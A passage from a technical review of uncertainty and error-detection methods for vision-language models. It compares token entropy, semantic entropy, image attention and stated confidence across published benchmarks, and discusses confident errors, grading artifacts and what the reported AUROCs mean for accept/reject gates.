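The most consistent evidence that entropy predicts errors comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: MathVista (mathematics with diagrams), HallusionBench (yes-or-no questions about pictures, some of them edited to mislead) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions in science and engineering). Answers were graded without an AI judge, by matching option letters or numbers against the answer key.

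They computed the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, then averaged it over the whole response, including the reasoning trace, and separately over the final answer. The table shows the averages for right and wrong answers in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), along with the AUROC of whole-response entropy.

| Model | Benchmark | Whole response, right | Whole response, wrong | AUROC | Final answer, right | Final answer, wrong |
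|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | HallusionBench | 0.393 | 0.687 | 0.85 | 0.137 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 2B | MathVista | 0.462 | 0.576 | 0.67 | 0.263 | 0.278 |
| Qwen 2B | MMMU-Pro | 0.582 | 0.717 | 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 8B | HallusionBench | 0.305 | 0.446 | 0.76 | 0.395 | 0.389 |
| Qwen 8B | MathVista | 0.350 | 0.438 | 0.64 | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Qwen 8B | MMMU-Pro | 0.440 | 0.586 | 0.74 | 0.321 | 0.419 |
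| GLM | HallusionBench | 0.369 | 0.537 | 0.76 | 0.096 | 0.055 |
| GLM | MathVista | 0.398 | 0.591 | 0.73 | 0.113 | 0.101 |
| GLM | MMMU-Pro | 0.534 | 0.697 | 0.71 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

In the study most favourable to entropy, wrong answers had higher whole-response entropy than correct ones in all nine pairs of model and benchmark, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The average AUROC was 0.72. Converting the differences into correlation coefficients between entropy and being wrong gives values from about 0.24 to 0.46, which are weak to moderate by the usual conventions.

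The entropy of the final answer alone was unreliable. In five pairs it was higher for wrong answers, although in two of those the difference was negligible. For Qwen 8B on HallusionBench there was almost no difference. For GLM it was lower for wrong answers on all three benchmarks, and clearly so on HallusionBench, where a gate based on it would tend to accept the wrong answers and reject the right ones. (The paper's wording about direction is inconsistent, and its main text calls GLM's reversed result "conventional", but the averages in its appendix leave no doubt.)

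Answer tokens usually have little entropy once the reasoning trace has settled the answer. In *Learning Where to Look* (2026), for example, a model that inspects parts of an image while it reasons had an average entropy of 0.229 for reasoning tokens and 0.006 for answer tokens.

### Attention to the image

Raghu and Pandev also tested whether the models kept using the picture. At every step, a VLM gives each earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that token contributes to the next one. Two annotators drew boxes around the parts of each picture that a person would need to answer the question. Raghu and Pandev compared the attention on those parts at the first reasoning token and the last answer token.

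It fell in all nine pairs, by an average of 53% to 91%. (For the smallest loss, the main text gives 53.3% and the appendix 56.8%.) Some decline is expected, because the picture stays the same size while the text competing with it for attention grows. In both Qwen models, the relevant region's share of the attention on the image rose while the total fell. Attention weights don't prove that a model has stopped using the picture, and Raghu and Pandev describe their evidence as correlational.

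GLM answered almost the same question about two maps, one original and one edited. It got the original right with an entropy-based confidence of 90.2% and the edited one wrong with a confidence of 87.2%. A gate with any sensible confidence threshold would treat both answers the same way. GLM's attention to the image did differ, lasting through the reasoning on the original map but fading on the edited one.

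Adding attention to the entropy score rarely helped. Raghu and Pandev trained a simple classifier on one benchmark and tested it on another, in 18 combinations. Including attention raised the AUROC in four and lowered it in the other 14.

They then tried a more targeted rule. The gate first accepts answers by entropy alone, then rejects the 5% of accepted answers with the least attention to the image, and finally loosens the entropy threshold until it accepts 90% of all answers again. This lowered the error rate among accepted answers in six combinations and raised it in 12. The largest reduction, for GLM on MMMU-Pro, was 1.94 percentage points, or about five of the roughly 260 accepted answers. The largest increase, on MathVista, was 1.87 points.

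Raghu and Pandev attribute the difference to the task. In a geometry problem, a model can take the numbers from the diagram early and then calculate without it, whereas other questions require it to keep referring to the image. The most confident fifth of GLM's answers fits this account, although the numbers are tiny. On MMMU-Pro, two of the six confident answers with little attention to the image were wrong, compared with three of the other 52. On MathVista, none of the eight were wrong, compared with four of the other 52. An operator would therefore have to know the type of question to decide whether to apply the rule.

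### Semantic entropy on medical images

Semantic entropy has produced both the best and the worst results on VLMs. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) tested LLaVA-Med, Med-Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 451 radiology questions from VQA-RAD and 500 questions about endoscopy images from KvasirVQA-x1. For each question, it computed semantic entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1 and used it to predict whether a separate answer, sampled at temperature 0.1, was correct. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged correctness. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.88.

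The highest and lowest scores both came from the endoscopy questions. With the default prompt and an entailment model to group the answers, entropy scored 0.76 on radiology and 0.88 on endoscopy for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 for Med-Gemma. If a hospital relied on the Qwen result but installed Med-Gemma, entropy would be much worse at flagging errors on the same images.

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much. On endoscopy, Med-Gemma's AUROC was 0.52 when the prompt asked for a bare label such as "polyp" and 0.70 when it asked for a short clinical phrase.

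The method used to group the answers can change the score even when the VLM, the images and the sampled answers stay the same. With bare labels on radiology, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.77 when the researchers grouped answers with an entailment model and 0.65 when they grouped them by the similarity of their numerical representations. In both cases they had attached the question to each answer. When they left the question out, the score with the second method rose to 0.78.

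*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports a similar effect on a larger scale. Across 18 combinations of models and datasets, including several VLMs, standard semantic entropy averaged 0.61, slightly below token entropy's 0.64. Using a different test of whether two answers state the same fact raised semantic entropy's average to 0.73. Some of the weak results for semantic entropy may therefore reflect poor grouping of answers.

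Sampling more answers improves error prediction, but only up to a point. Semantic entropy from a single answer is always zero, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. For Qwen2.5-VL on radiology, Gautam and colleagues found that most of the improvement came by 10 to 15 samples and that going up to 30 added at most 0.02, which they treat as possible noise.

### A comparison of nine models

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares nine uncertainty scores on nine models, including Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its main test measures how well a score separates 150 clear VizWiz questions from three problem groups: 150 with a poor photograph, 150 with an invalid or subjective question, and 122 where the photograph doesn't settle the answer. The test doesn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so its results are easy to misread as a measure of error prediction.

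Semantic entropy detected poor photographs with an AUROC that ranged from 0.67 on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.87 on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Token entropy, which Gemini doesn't provide, ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on the six open models. These figures are higher than most for detecting errors, but a model can answer correctly from a poor photograph and wrongly from a good one. P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, was often worse than guessing. On Gemma 4 12B its AUROC for poor photographs was 0.29, which means the model was usually more confident in its answers about poor photographs than about clear ones.

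In a second test, Wang and colleagues did examine errors, using 462 questions about CLEVR scenes. These are computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, so the correct answers follow from the data used to generate them. The researchers degraded the images or the wording of the questions and looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, caused this change in 40.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about object attributes.

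The median AUROC for identifying those changed answers was 0.69 using the uncertainty score on the degraded input and 0.60 using the change in the score. Across 1,902 combinations of model, score, question type and damage, the link between a rise in uncertainty and a new error was clearly positive in 693, clearly negative in 115, and too weak or uncertain to classify in the rest. A monitor that relies on a rise in uncertainty would therefore miss many errors caused by damaged images.

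### Answer length and unfinished answers

Some of these correlations may come from something simpler than uncertainty, such as answer length. Wang and colleagues tested whether the number of words in an answer could separate poor photographs from clear ones. On Gemma 4 12B, word count alone had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy.

This is probably because Gemma declined to answer 71% of the questions about poor photographs but only 3% of those about clear ones, and a refusal differs in length from a normal short answer. After the researchers corrected for length, the best score based on sampled answers was only 0.67. For InternVL3.5-8B, which seldom refused, length alone scored 0.50, while the best corrected score was 0.85. A gate that mainly detects refusals adds little, because the user can already see from the text that the model has declined to answer.

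Raghu and Pandev found that longer responses were more often wrong for all three of their reasoning models, too. When they combined entropy, length and attention in one classifier, higher entropy raised the predicted chance of a wrong answer for Qwen 8B in all six tests but lowered it for GLM in all six. The classifier's weights are hard to interpret when its inputs are correlated, but they suggest that some of GLM's apparent link between entropy and errors overlaps with the link between length and errors.

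Unfinished answers can distort the correlation in either direction. Raghu and Pandev excluded 325 of their 2,700 responses, including 125 of the 300 from Qwen 2B on MMMU-Pro, because the model had reached its length limit, often while repeating itself. A deployed gate would also have to handle these responses, and a model stuck in a loop may well have low entropy.

In the CLEVR test, unfinished answers made uncertainty seem better at predicting errors than it was. About 80% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's changes from right to wrong involved answers cut off by the output limit. When Wang and colleagues removed those cases, the median AUROC for the change in uncertainty fell from 0.66 to 0.50, so the higher score had mostly reflected cut-off answers.

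### Mixing easy and hard questions

A score can appear to detect errors when it only separates hard questions from easy ones. Suppose a test contains 100 easy questions, of which the model gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 50 right. The entropy is 0.3 on every easy question and 0.6 on every hard one. Within each set the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, but for the two sets together it is 0.74. If users send the same mixture of questions, the score is useful because the gate will reject the harder ones. It would not help a clinic whose questions are all like those in one of the sets.

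Mixing benchmarks can also hide a correlation between entropy and errors. Entropy separates right from wrong answers to some degree on both MMMU-Pro and MathVista, but one threshold can't work for both. For Qwen 8B, right answers on MMMU-Pro had an average entropy of 0.440, while wrong answers on MathVista had 0.438. A threshold of 0.40, which lies between the averages for right and wrong answers on MathVista, would reject more than half of the right answers on MMMU-Pro if their entropies are spread evenly around the average. Qwen 2B shows the same overlap.

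The transfer tests in *Don't Blink* are less demanding for entropy than they may sound. A classifier whose only input is entropy can only rank answers by entropy, so its AUROC on a new benchmark doesn't depend on where it was trained, as long as it learned that higher entropy makes an error more likely. GLM's AUROC on MMMU-Pro was 0.712 whether the classifier was trained on HallusionBench or MathVista. The tests show that ranking answers by entropy still helps predict errors on a new benchmark, but they don't show that an entropy threshold chosen on one benchmark works on another.

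### Who decides which answers are right

Every AUROC depends on which answers are labelled right or wrong, and an automatic grader can mislabel many of them. In an extreme example from Wang and colleagues, a simple grader that searched the model's answer for the reference string put Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on counting questions at 12.7%, partly because it couldn't match "three" with "3". A grader that converted number words to digits put the accuracy at 98.7%. A study of uncertainty that used the first grader would have counted most of the right answers as errors, including confident ones.

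Random grading errors make an uncertainty score look less predictive than it is. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and entropy has a true AUROC of 0.80. If the grader mislabels 10% of the answers at random, the measured AUROC drops to 0.70. Grading errors could have caused some of the low figures from Hoche and colleagues, since their judge was a fairly small language model, although they cite earlier work in which such judges agreed well with people.

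Systematic grading errors can make an uncertainty score look better at predicting wrong answers than it is. If a judge tends to mark long answers wrong, and long answers also tend to get high uncertainty scores, high uncertainty will correlate with being marked wrong even when the answers are correct. Neither Hoche and colleagues nor Gautam and colleagues report a correction for length.

Results also depend on whether researchers grade the answer from greedy decoding or the most common answer among several samples. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, switching from the greedy answer to the most common one raised the result for the improved version of semantic entropy from 0.73 to 0.76. Grading the most common answer may suit a score based on agreement, because it is the answer the samples agree on most.

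### The choice of threshold

Early work often reported results at a single threshold. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024) presented *VL-Uncertainty*, which they called the first framework for detecting VLM hallucinations from uncertainty. They made five versions of each question by blurring the image to different degrees and having a language model reword the text. They then computed the semantic entropy of the model's five answers and predicted an error whenever the entropy exceeded 1. Across ten models, 54–66% of these predictions were correct on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and 64–92% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

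These percentages are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. A detector that never predicts an error would score 92% on a model that answers 92% of the questions correctly. A detector with an entropy threshold of 1 could come close to this, because it never flags five answers split between two options. Even a three-to-two split has an entropy of only 0.67 nats, or 0.97 bits. The detector could therefore flag almost nothing on yes-or-no questions.

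The method's results also depend on its settings. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions, it reached 82.1% with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Other ranges of blur gave between 74.3% and 76.2% on the same questions and model, and a different language model for the rewording gave as little as 50.9%. When many settings are compared on the same questions, the best result tends to overstate how well the method will do on new ones. *VLM-UQBench* later found that the method usually did no better than ordinary semantic entropy at spotting problem inputs.

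More recent studies mostly report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, uses it to compare uncertainty scores on five models and five benchmarks. Some studies also tune and test on separate data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 27 scores for models that operate software from screenshots, averages its results over 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

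### What these AUROCs mean for a gate

Token entropy can reasonably be expected to have an AUROC of about 0.65 on short answers from small open models. For whole-response entropy in reasoning models, the nine results from Raghu and Pandev average 0.72, and the best is 0.85. The table converts these AUROCs into results for a gate, assuming that the model gets 20% of its answers wrong and that the entropies of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

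| AUROC | Error rate after rejecting the most uncertain 20% | Share of answers the gate can accept with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | none |
| 0.65 | 17% | 1% |
| 0.72 | 15% | 13% |
| 0.85 | 10% | 54% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 84% |

At 0.65, a doctor would have to review one answer in five to lower the error rate among the rest from 20% to 17%. At 0.72, the same amount of review lowers the error rate further, but the doctor would still have to review 87% of the answers to get it down to 5%. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found the same limit with stated confidence on brain scans.

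Entropy with an AUROC of 0.65 or 0.72 can still be useful for deciding which answers to check first, since it takes almost no computation when the probabilities are available. But these AUROCs are too low to justify accepting an answer unchecked when errors have serious consequences.

The evidence on token entropy comes from open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Outsiders can't test whether token entropy predicts errors better or worse in commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

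## Confident errors: low entropy and a wrong answer

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with low measured uncertainty. Such errors are possible because calculating entropy doesn't involve the correct answer. If training has closely tied a shape to the word "pouch", the model will put nearly all its probability on "pouch" whenever it detects that shape, even if the picture shows a bag.

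*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Its confidence, computed from token probabilities, was at least 0.9 for every answer and averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 would have let through all 888 wrong ones. The paper concludes that the confidence carried no information about errors on this task. The results don't establish this, because answers at 0.9999 may still have been right more often than answers at 0.99. The paper also warns that short answers can push token probabilities towards 1 regardless of how well calibrated the model is.

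### Uncertainty in the image and ignorance in the model

*FUSE* (2026) measures both aleatoric uncertainty in VLMs, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

Output entropy mixes the two. Suppose ten models classify two photographs. The first is so blurred that every model gives "strawberry" and "raspberry" a probability of 0.5 each. The second is sharp but shows an unfamiliar fruit. Five models give "strawberry" 0.99 and "raspberry" 0.01, and the other five do the reverse. In both cases the average prediction is 0.5 for each fruit. The entropy of this average is the sum of the average entropy of the individual models' predictions and the disagreement between them.

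| Entropy in nats | Blurred photograph | Unfamiliar fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction of ten models | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average within each model | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Disagreement between models | 0 | 0.637 |

Someone who runs only one of these models sees an entropy of 0.693 for the blurred photograph and 0.056 for the unfamiliar fruit. At least half of the models are wrong about the fruit, but the low entropy of each one gives no sign of the error.

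Entropy also doesn't reliably measure uncertainty in the image. It can be high for a sharp picture because several answers or wordings are acceptable. If the image encoder passes only one interpretation of an ambiguous picture to the language model, entropy can be low.

*FUSE* looks for ambiguity in the numerical representations of the image and the question as well as in the output. But it estimates ignorance from variation in the model's predictions for a fixed input. A model that lacks the information to answer correctly but gives the same answer every time shows no such variation.

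### When language habits outweigh the picture

Language models learn which words usually go together, and they can answer from these associations when they should rely on the image. In the fruit experiment by Gupta and colleagues, for example, models without access to the photograph mostly wrote "banana". Such associations help when a picture is typical but mislead the model when it is unusual, and the model can be equally confident in both cases.

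*VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that language habits can hide a model's uncertainty about what it sees. If a model misreads a diagram and then reasons fluently from the misreading, a single confidence score for the whole response will mostly reflect the reasoning. The paper therefore trains models to state one confidence for perception and another for reasoning. Long responses may add to the problem, since *Don't Blink* found that attention to the image can fade as the text grows.

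Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, tested whether confidence falls as increasing noise obscures the parts of each image needed for the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence, computed from token probabilities, barely changed. In a separate test on mathematics problems with diagrams, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence fell slightly when the image was noisy or partly covered, and rose slightly when the viewpoint was changed or a mosaic effect was applied.

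They then retrained the model, rewarding it for being less confident about a noisy copy of an image than about the original. Damaging the images now lowered its confidence several times as much as before. But the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 on the original images, and from 0.600 to 0.602 on the noisy ones. A model's confidence can respond strongly to image damage and still be poor at predicting which answers are wrong.

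### How Visual Semantic Entropy works

*Visual Semantic Entropy* examines why repeated sampling misses some errors and proposes adding noise to the image to expose them. Its first experiment used VILP, a set of questions whose wording suggests one answer while the picture shows another. The researchers measured how definite Qwen2.5-VL's internal representation of the image was for each question it had answered wrongly.

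To do this, they used the logit lens. A language model normally multiplies its final list of numbers by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The researchers applied the same matrix to each visual token, which gave a probability distribution over words for each part of the image. They then computed the entropy of each distribution and averaged the results over the image. A low average means the distributions tend to be concentrated on a few words.

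They then compared the 20% of images with the lowest average to the 20% with the highest. Every answer in both groups was wrong, so a good uncertainty score would be high in both. Semantic entropy was high only for the images with the least definite representations. It stayed low for those with the most definite representations because the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

Adding faint noise to the image before each sample led the models to give other answers. Across two models and two datasets, entropy increased by an average of 0.075 to 0.163 nats. Three of the four increases were statistically significant, but all were small. With ten samples, one answer that differs from the other nine raises semantic entropy from zero to 0.33 nats, so even the largest average increase amounts to about one new differing answer for every two questions. Many of these errors probably remained undetected.

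The comparison doesn't prove that definite image representations cause the repeated answers, because familiar objects might produce both a definite representation and a strong language prior.

The full measure has five steps:

1. The VLM answers the question about the original image with greedy decoding. The score will apply to this answer.
2. The software makes ten copies of the image and adds different random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 20.
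3. The VLM answers the same question once for each copy, at temperature 1.
4. A smaller language model estimates how far apart the ten answers are in meaning, and an algorithm groups the close ones. The most central answer in each group represents it.
5. The software computes the average distance between the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

The formula for the last step is

u = Σ wⱼ wₖ d(pⱼ, pₖ)

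Here w is a group's share of the answers, p is its representative answer, and d is the distance in meaning between two representatives. The sum counts every pair of different groups twice, once in each order.

Suppose the ten copies produce "pouch" six times, "bag" three times and "pocket" once. Suppose also that the distance is 0.5 between "pouch" and "bag", 0.4 between "pouch" and "pocket", and 0.6 between "bag" and "pocket". Then

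u = 2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.264

If all ten answers were "pouch", the result would be zero. Ordinary semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it would be the same if the three "bag" answers had been "lorry". The new score would be higher with "lorry" because it is further from "pouch" in meaning than "bag" is.

### Why rewording the question confuses the result

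VL-Uncertainty, the 2024 method, alters both the image and the wording of a question and computes entropy over the answers. If the answers vary, the cause could be an ambiguous image or a model that is sensitive to phrasing.

To find out which matters more, *Visual Semantic Entropy* combined several rewordings of each VILP question with several noisy copies of its image, collected an answer for every combination, and grouped the answers by meaning. Text purity is the share of a group's answers that came from its most common rewording, and image purity is the share that came from its most common noisy copy. If the wording determines the answer, each group will consist mostly of answers to one rewording, and text purity will be high.

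| Model | Text purity | Image purity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.3% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 37.4% | 34.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 47.8% | 40.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.1% | 43.4% |

Text purity was higher for all four models, though only slightly for Gemma 3. The gap depends partly on how much the questions and images were changed. On another dataset, a separate model that represents images and text together was used to measure these changes, and the reworded questions were more than four times as far from their originals as the noisy images were from theirs. Stronger noise might have narrowed the gap.

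Sensitivity to wording can also help predict errors, although rewording makes it harder to tell where the uncertainty comes from. In the same paper's tests on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require everyday knowledge, a method that reworded only the question had an AUROC of 0.731 with Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.702 for ordinary semantic entropy.

### How much the noisy images help

The evaluation covered five benchmarks and five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, but only A-OKVQA was run on all five models. The table gives the average AUROC over the models tested on each benchmark.

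| Benchmark | Models tested | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (everyday knowledge) | 5 | 0.715 | 0.775 |
| OKVQA (general knowledge) | 4 | 0.734 | 0.758 |
| MM-Vet (mixed open-ended questions) | 2 | 0.719 | 0.780 |
| VILP (misleading questions) | 2 | 0.598 | 0.658 |
| VLMs are Biased (misleading images) | 2 | 0.714 | 0.801 |

The new measure did better in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average rose from 0.705 to 0.759. Suppose again that a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and that the scores follow bell curves. A gate that allows 5% errors could then accept about a quarter of the answers instead of 9%, but someone would still have to check the rest.

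On VILP, where confident errors are the main concern, the benefit differed between the two models. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL but only from 0.660 to 0.665 for Gemma 3.

Most of the improvement came from the noise. On A-OKVQA, adding noise to ordinary semantic entropy raised its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 on the three models tested, while the new way of scoring answers added at most another 0.02. Noise confined to the objects mentioned in the question or answer worked better (0.791) than noise confined to the rest of the picture (0.752), which suggests that the method measures more than a general sensitivity to noise.

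The method needs 11 model calls per question instead of one. Ordinary semantic entropy needs the same number, but it can process the image once and reuse the result for every sample, whereas each noisy copy must be encoded separately. Using more copies improved the results up to about 15, with little gain beyond that. Stronger noise made the results slightly worse, probably because it also destroys details the model needs to answer correctly.

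### Stated confidence

Users of closed models often can't get token probabilities, so they may ask the model how sure it is. Early tests of this approach gave poor results. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) tested two models on 39 difficult images. Gemini Pro Vision was right 50% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 88%.

In a follow-up, *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) gave GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus images with five levels of noise, blur or compression, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. As the damage increased, accuracy fell faster than stated confidence. In one example, GPT-4V correctly saw a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

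For counting questions, the researchers asked each model for a range that it was 95% sure contained the true number. In most tests, the ranges contained it less than 25% of the time. The models sometimes refused to answer when an image was badly damaged, and the researchers left these refusals out of the accuracy figures. A refusal is a sign of uncertainty, so the figures for answered questions understate how often the models signalled a problem. The test sets were small, with 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks.

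Some newer models are much better calibrated on undamaged images. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence on MMMU-Pro. It was 0.047 for OpenAI's o3, a model that can manipulate images as part of its reasoning, compared with 0.321 for GPT-4.1 and 0.496 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But o3's ECE on MathVista was 0.242. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

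*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on damaged images. It used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, and applied six kinds of damage at three levels. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 conditions, including the undamaged images. Its average token probability was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones under most conditions, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.99.

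But those AUROCs are based on very few errors. The model was right on 99 of the 100 undamaged photographs, so the AUROC of 0.92 on them depends on how one wrong answer ranked. The exception was severe darkening, which reduced accuracy from 99% to 22% and produced 78 errors, more than the other 18 conditions combined. Average token probability fell by only 0.06, and the AUROC of token probability was 0.62. A second small model, SmolVLM, failed in the same way, with an accuracy of 42% and an AUROC of 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches the model, which in this case would mean rejecting pictures that are too dark.

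Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence may not make that confidence depend on the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B and a version retrained with the method from *VL-Calibration*. The test replaced the model's written description of the picture with a substantially different one, then measured its stated confidence again. The confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases for the original model and in 82–90% for the retrained one. The comparison is imperfect because the two models report confidence in different formats. But a larger retrained model had an ECE of only 0.081, so confidence can evidently be well calibrated without depending on the description.

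Yang and colleagues also measured confidence just before and after expressions such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in the models' reasoning. In 78.5% of these cases, the original model's confidence changed by no more than 0.02. Neither model's confidence fell consistently after such expressions.

### Errors that survive every probe

The best argument for more probing is that unstable answers are often wrong. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested models with harmless changes to images and questions, such as shifting a picture by a few pixels or rephrasing the question. Answers that stayed the same were much more likely to be right. The stability of small open models' answers also helped predict whether much larger closed models would be correct, which could reduce the cost of probing an expensive model.

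Probing works when a small change can switch the model's answer to the right one, or at least to a different wrong one. Extra calls help if each noisy copy has even a small chance of changing the answer. If no harmless change alters the answer, the score stays at zero however many copies the software makes.

The clearest measurements of such errors come from text-only models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in greedy decoding and in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. This follows almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy is low when the samples agree. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent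 ones or slightly more. As models improve, sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

A model can repeat a wrong answer even when the question is reworded. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave text models the same questions in several formats and found that common error-detection methods mostly detect inconsistency. In one medical question about a pregnant woman, Llama3-8B changed its answer when the researchers reordered the options. The version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A consistency check would flag only the first model.

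VLMs make similar errors about pictures. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether two lines are the same length and whether they are different lengths. Models often answered both questions consistently but wrongly. Performance did not improve steadily with model size.

A second model can catch some of these errors because different models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the internal activations of both the answering model and a second model. It reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for a classifier that used only the answering model's activations.

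This approach needs labelled examples and access to at least the second model's weights. It also can't be relied on to catch mistakes that both models make. The low overlap was measured on text questions, and it could be higher for VLMs that share an image encoder or learned the same biases from similar data.

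## Which tokens carry the uncertainty

Grammar or the preceding words nearly determine most tokens in an answer, so a model is uncertain about only a few. A model asked about a photograph will almost certainly write "image" after "The fruit in the", but it may be unsure which fruit to name. Researchers first studied this uneven spread of entropy in text-only models and have since found it in VLMs. But many of the most uncertain tokens in VLMs are connecting words such as "however", which don't describe the picture.

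### How unevenly entropy is spread

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a text-only reasoning model, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had less than 0.01 nats, while a fifth had more than 0.672, close to the 0.69 nats of an even choice between two words. The less uncertain half therefore contributed at most 4% of the total entropy.

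The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or introduce an assumption, such as "suppose".

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the 60% of tokens lowest in entropy adding almost nothing to the total, so the paper treats average entropy as a rough measure of how often transition words occur. The higher average entropy that Raghu and Pandev found in wrong answers may therefore have come partly from models changing direction more often on questions they got wrong.

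### Tokens that change the rest of the answer

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) defines a forking token as one whose replacement by a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. The paper tests for such tokens by experiment instead of inferring them from entropy.

They started with an answer GPT-3.5 had written with greedy decoding. At each token, they listed up to ten candidates with a probability of at least 5%, inserted each one, and had the model write 30 continuations from it. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation. This gave a distribution over final answers at each point in the text, and they used a statistical test to look for points where that distribution shifted abruptly. The method used about a million tokens per answer, so they tested only 30 questions per task.

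| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt shift |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 43% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27% |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% |
| Following a series of coin flips | 0% |

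In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the model wrote "Mia" in its first step of reasoning. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last.

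Some forks occurred at tokens with no obvious importance. In a GSM8K problem about weekly consumption, the most likely result depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by". The bracket only introduced extra detail, but the model calculated differently after it.

Wang and colleagues also tested the influence of uncertain tokens by changing the temperature only at tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats or only at the others. Lowering the temperature reduced scores more at the uncertain tokens than at the others. Raising it did more harm at the other tokens, where it could make the model write nonsense.

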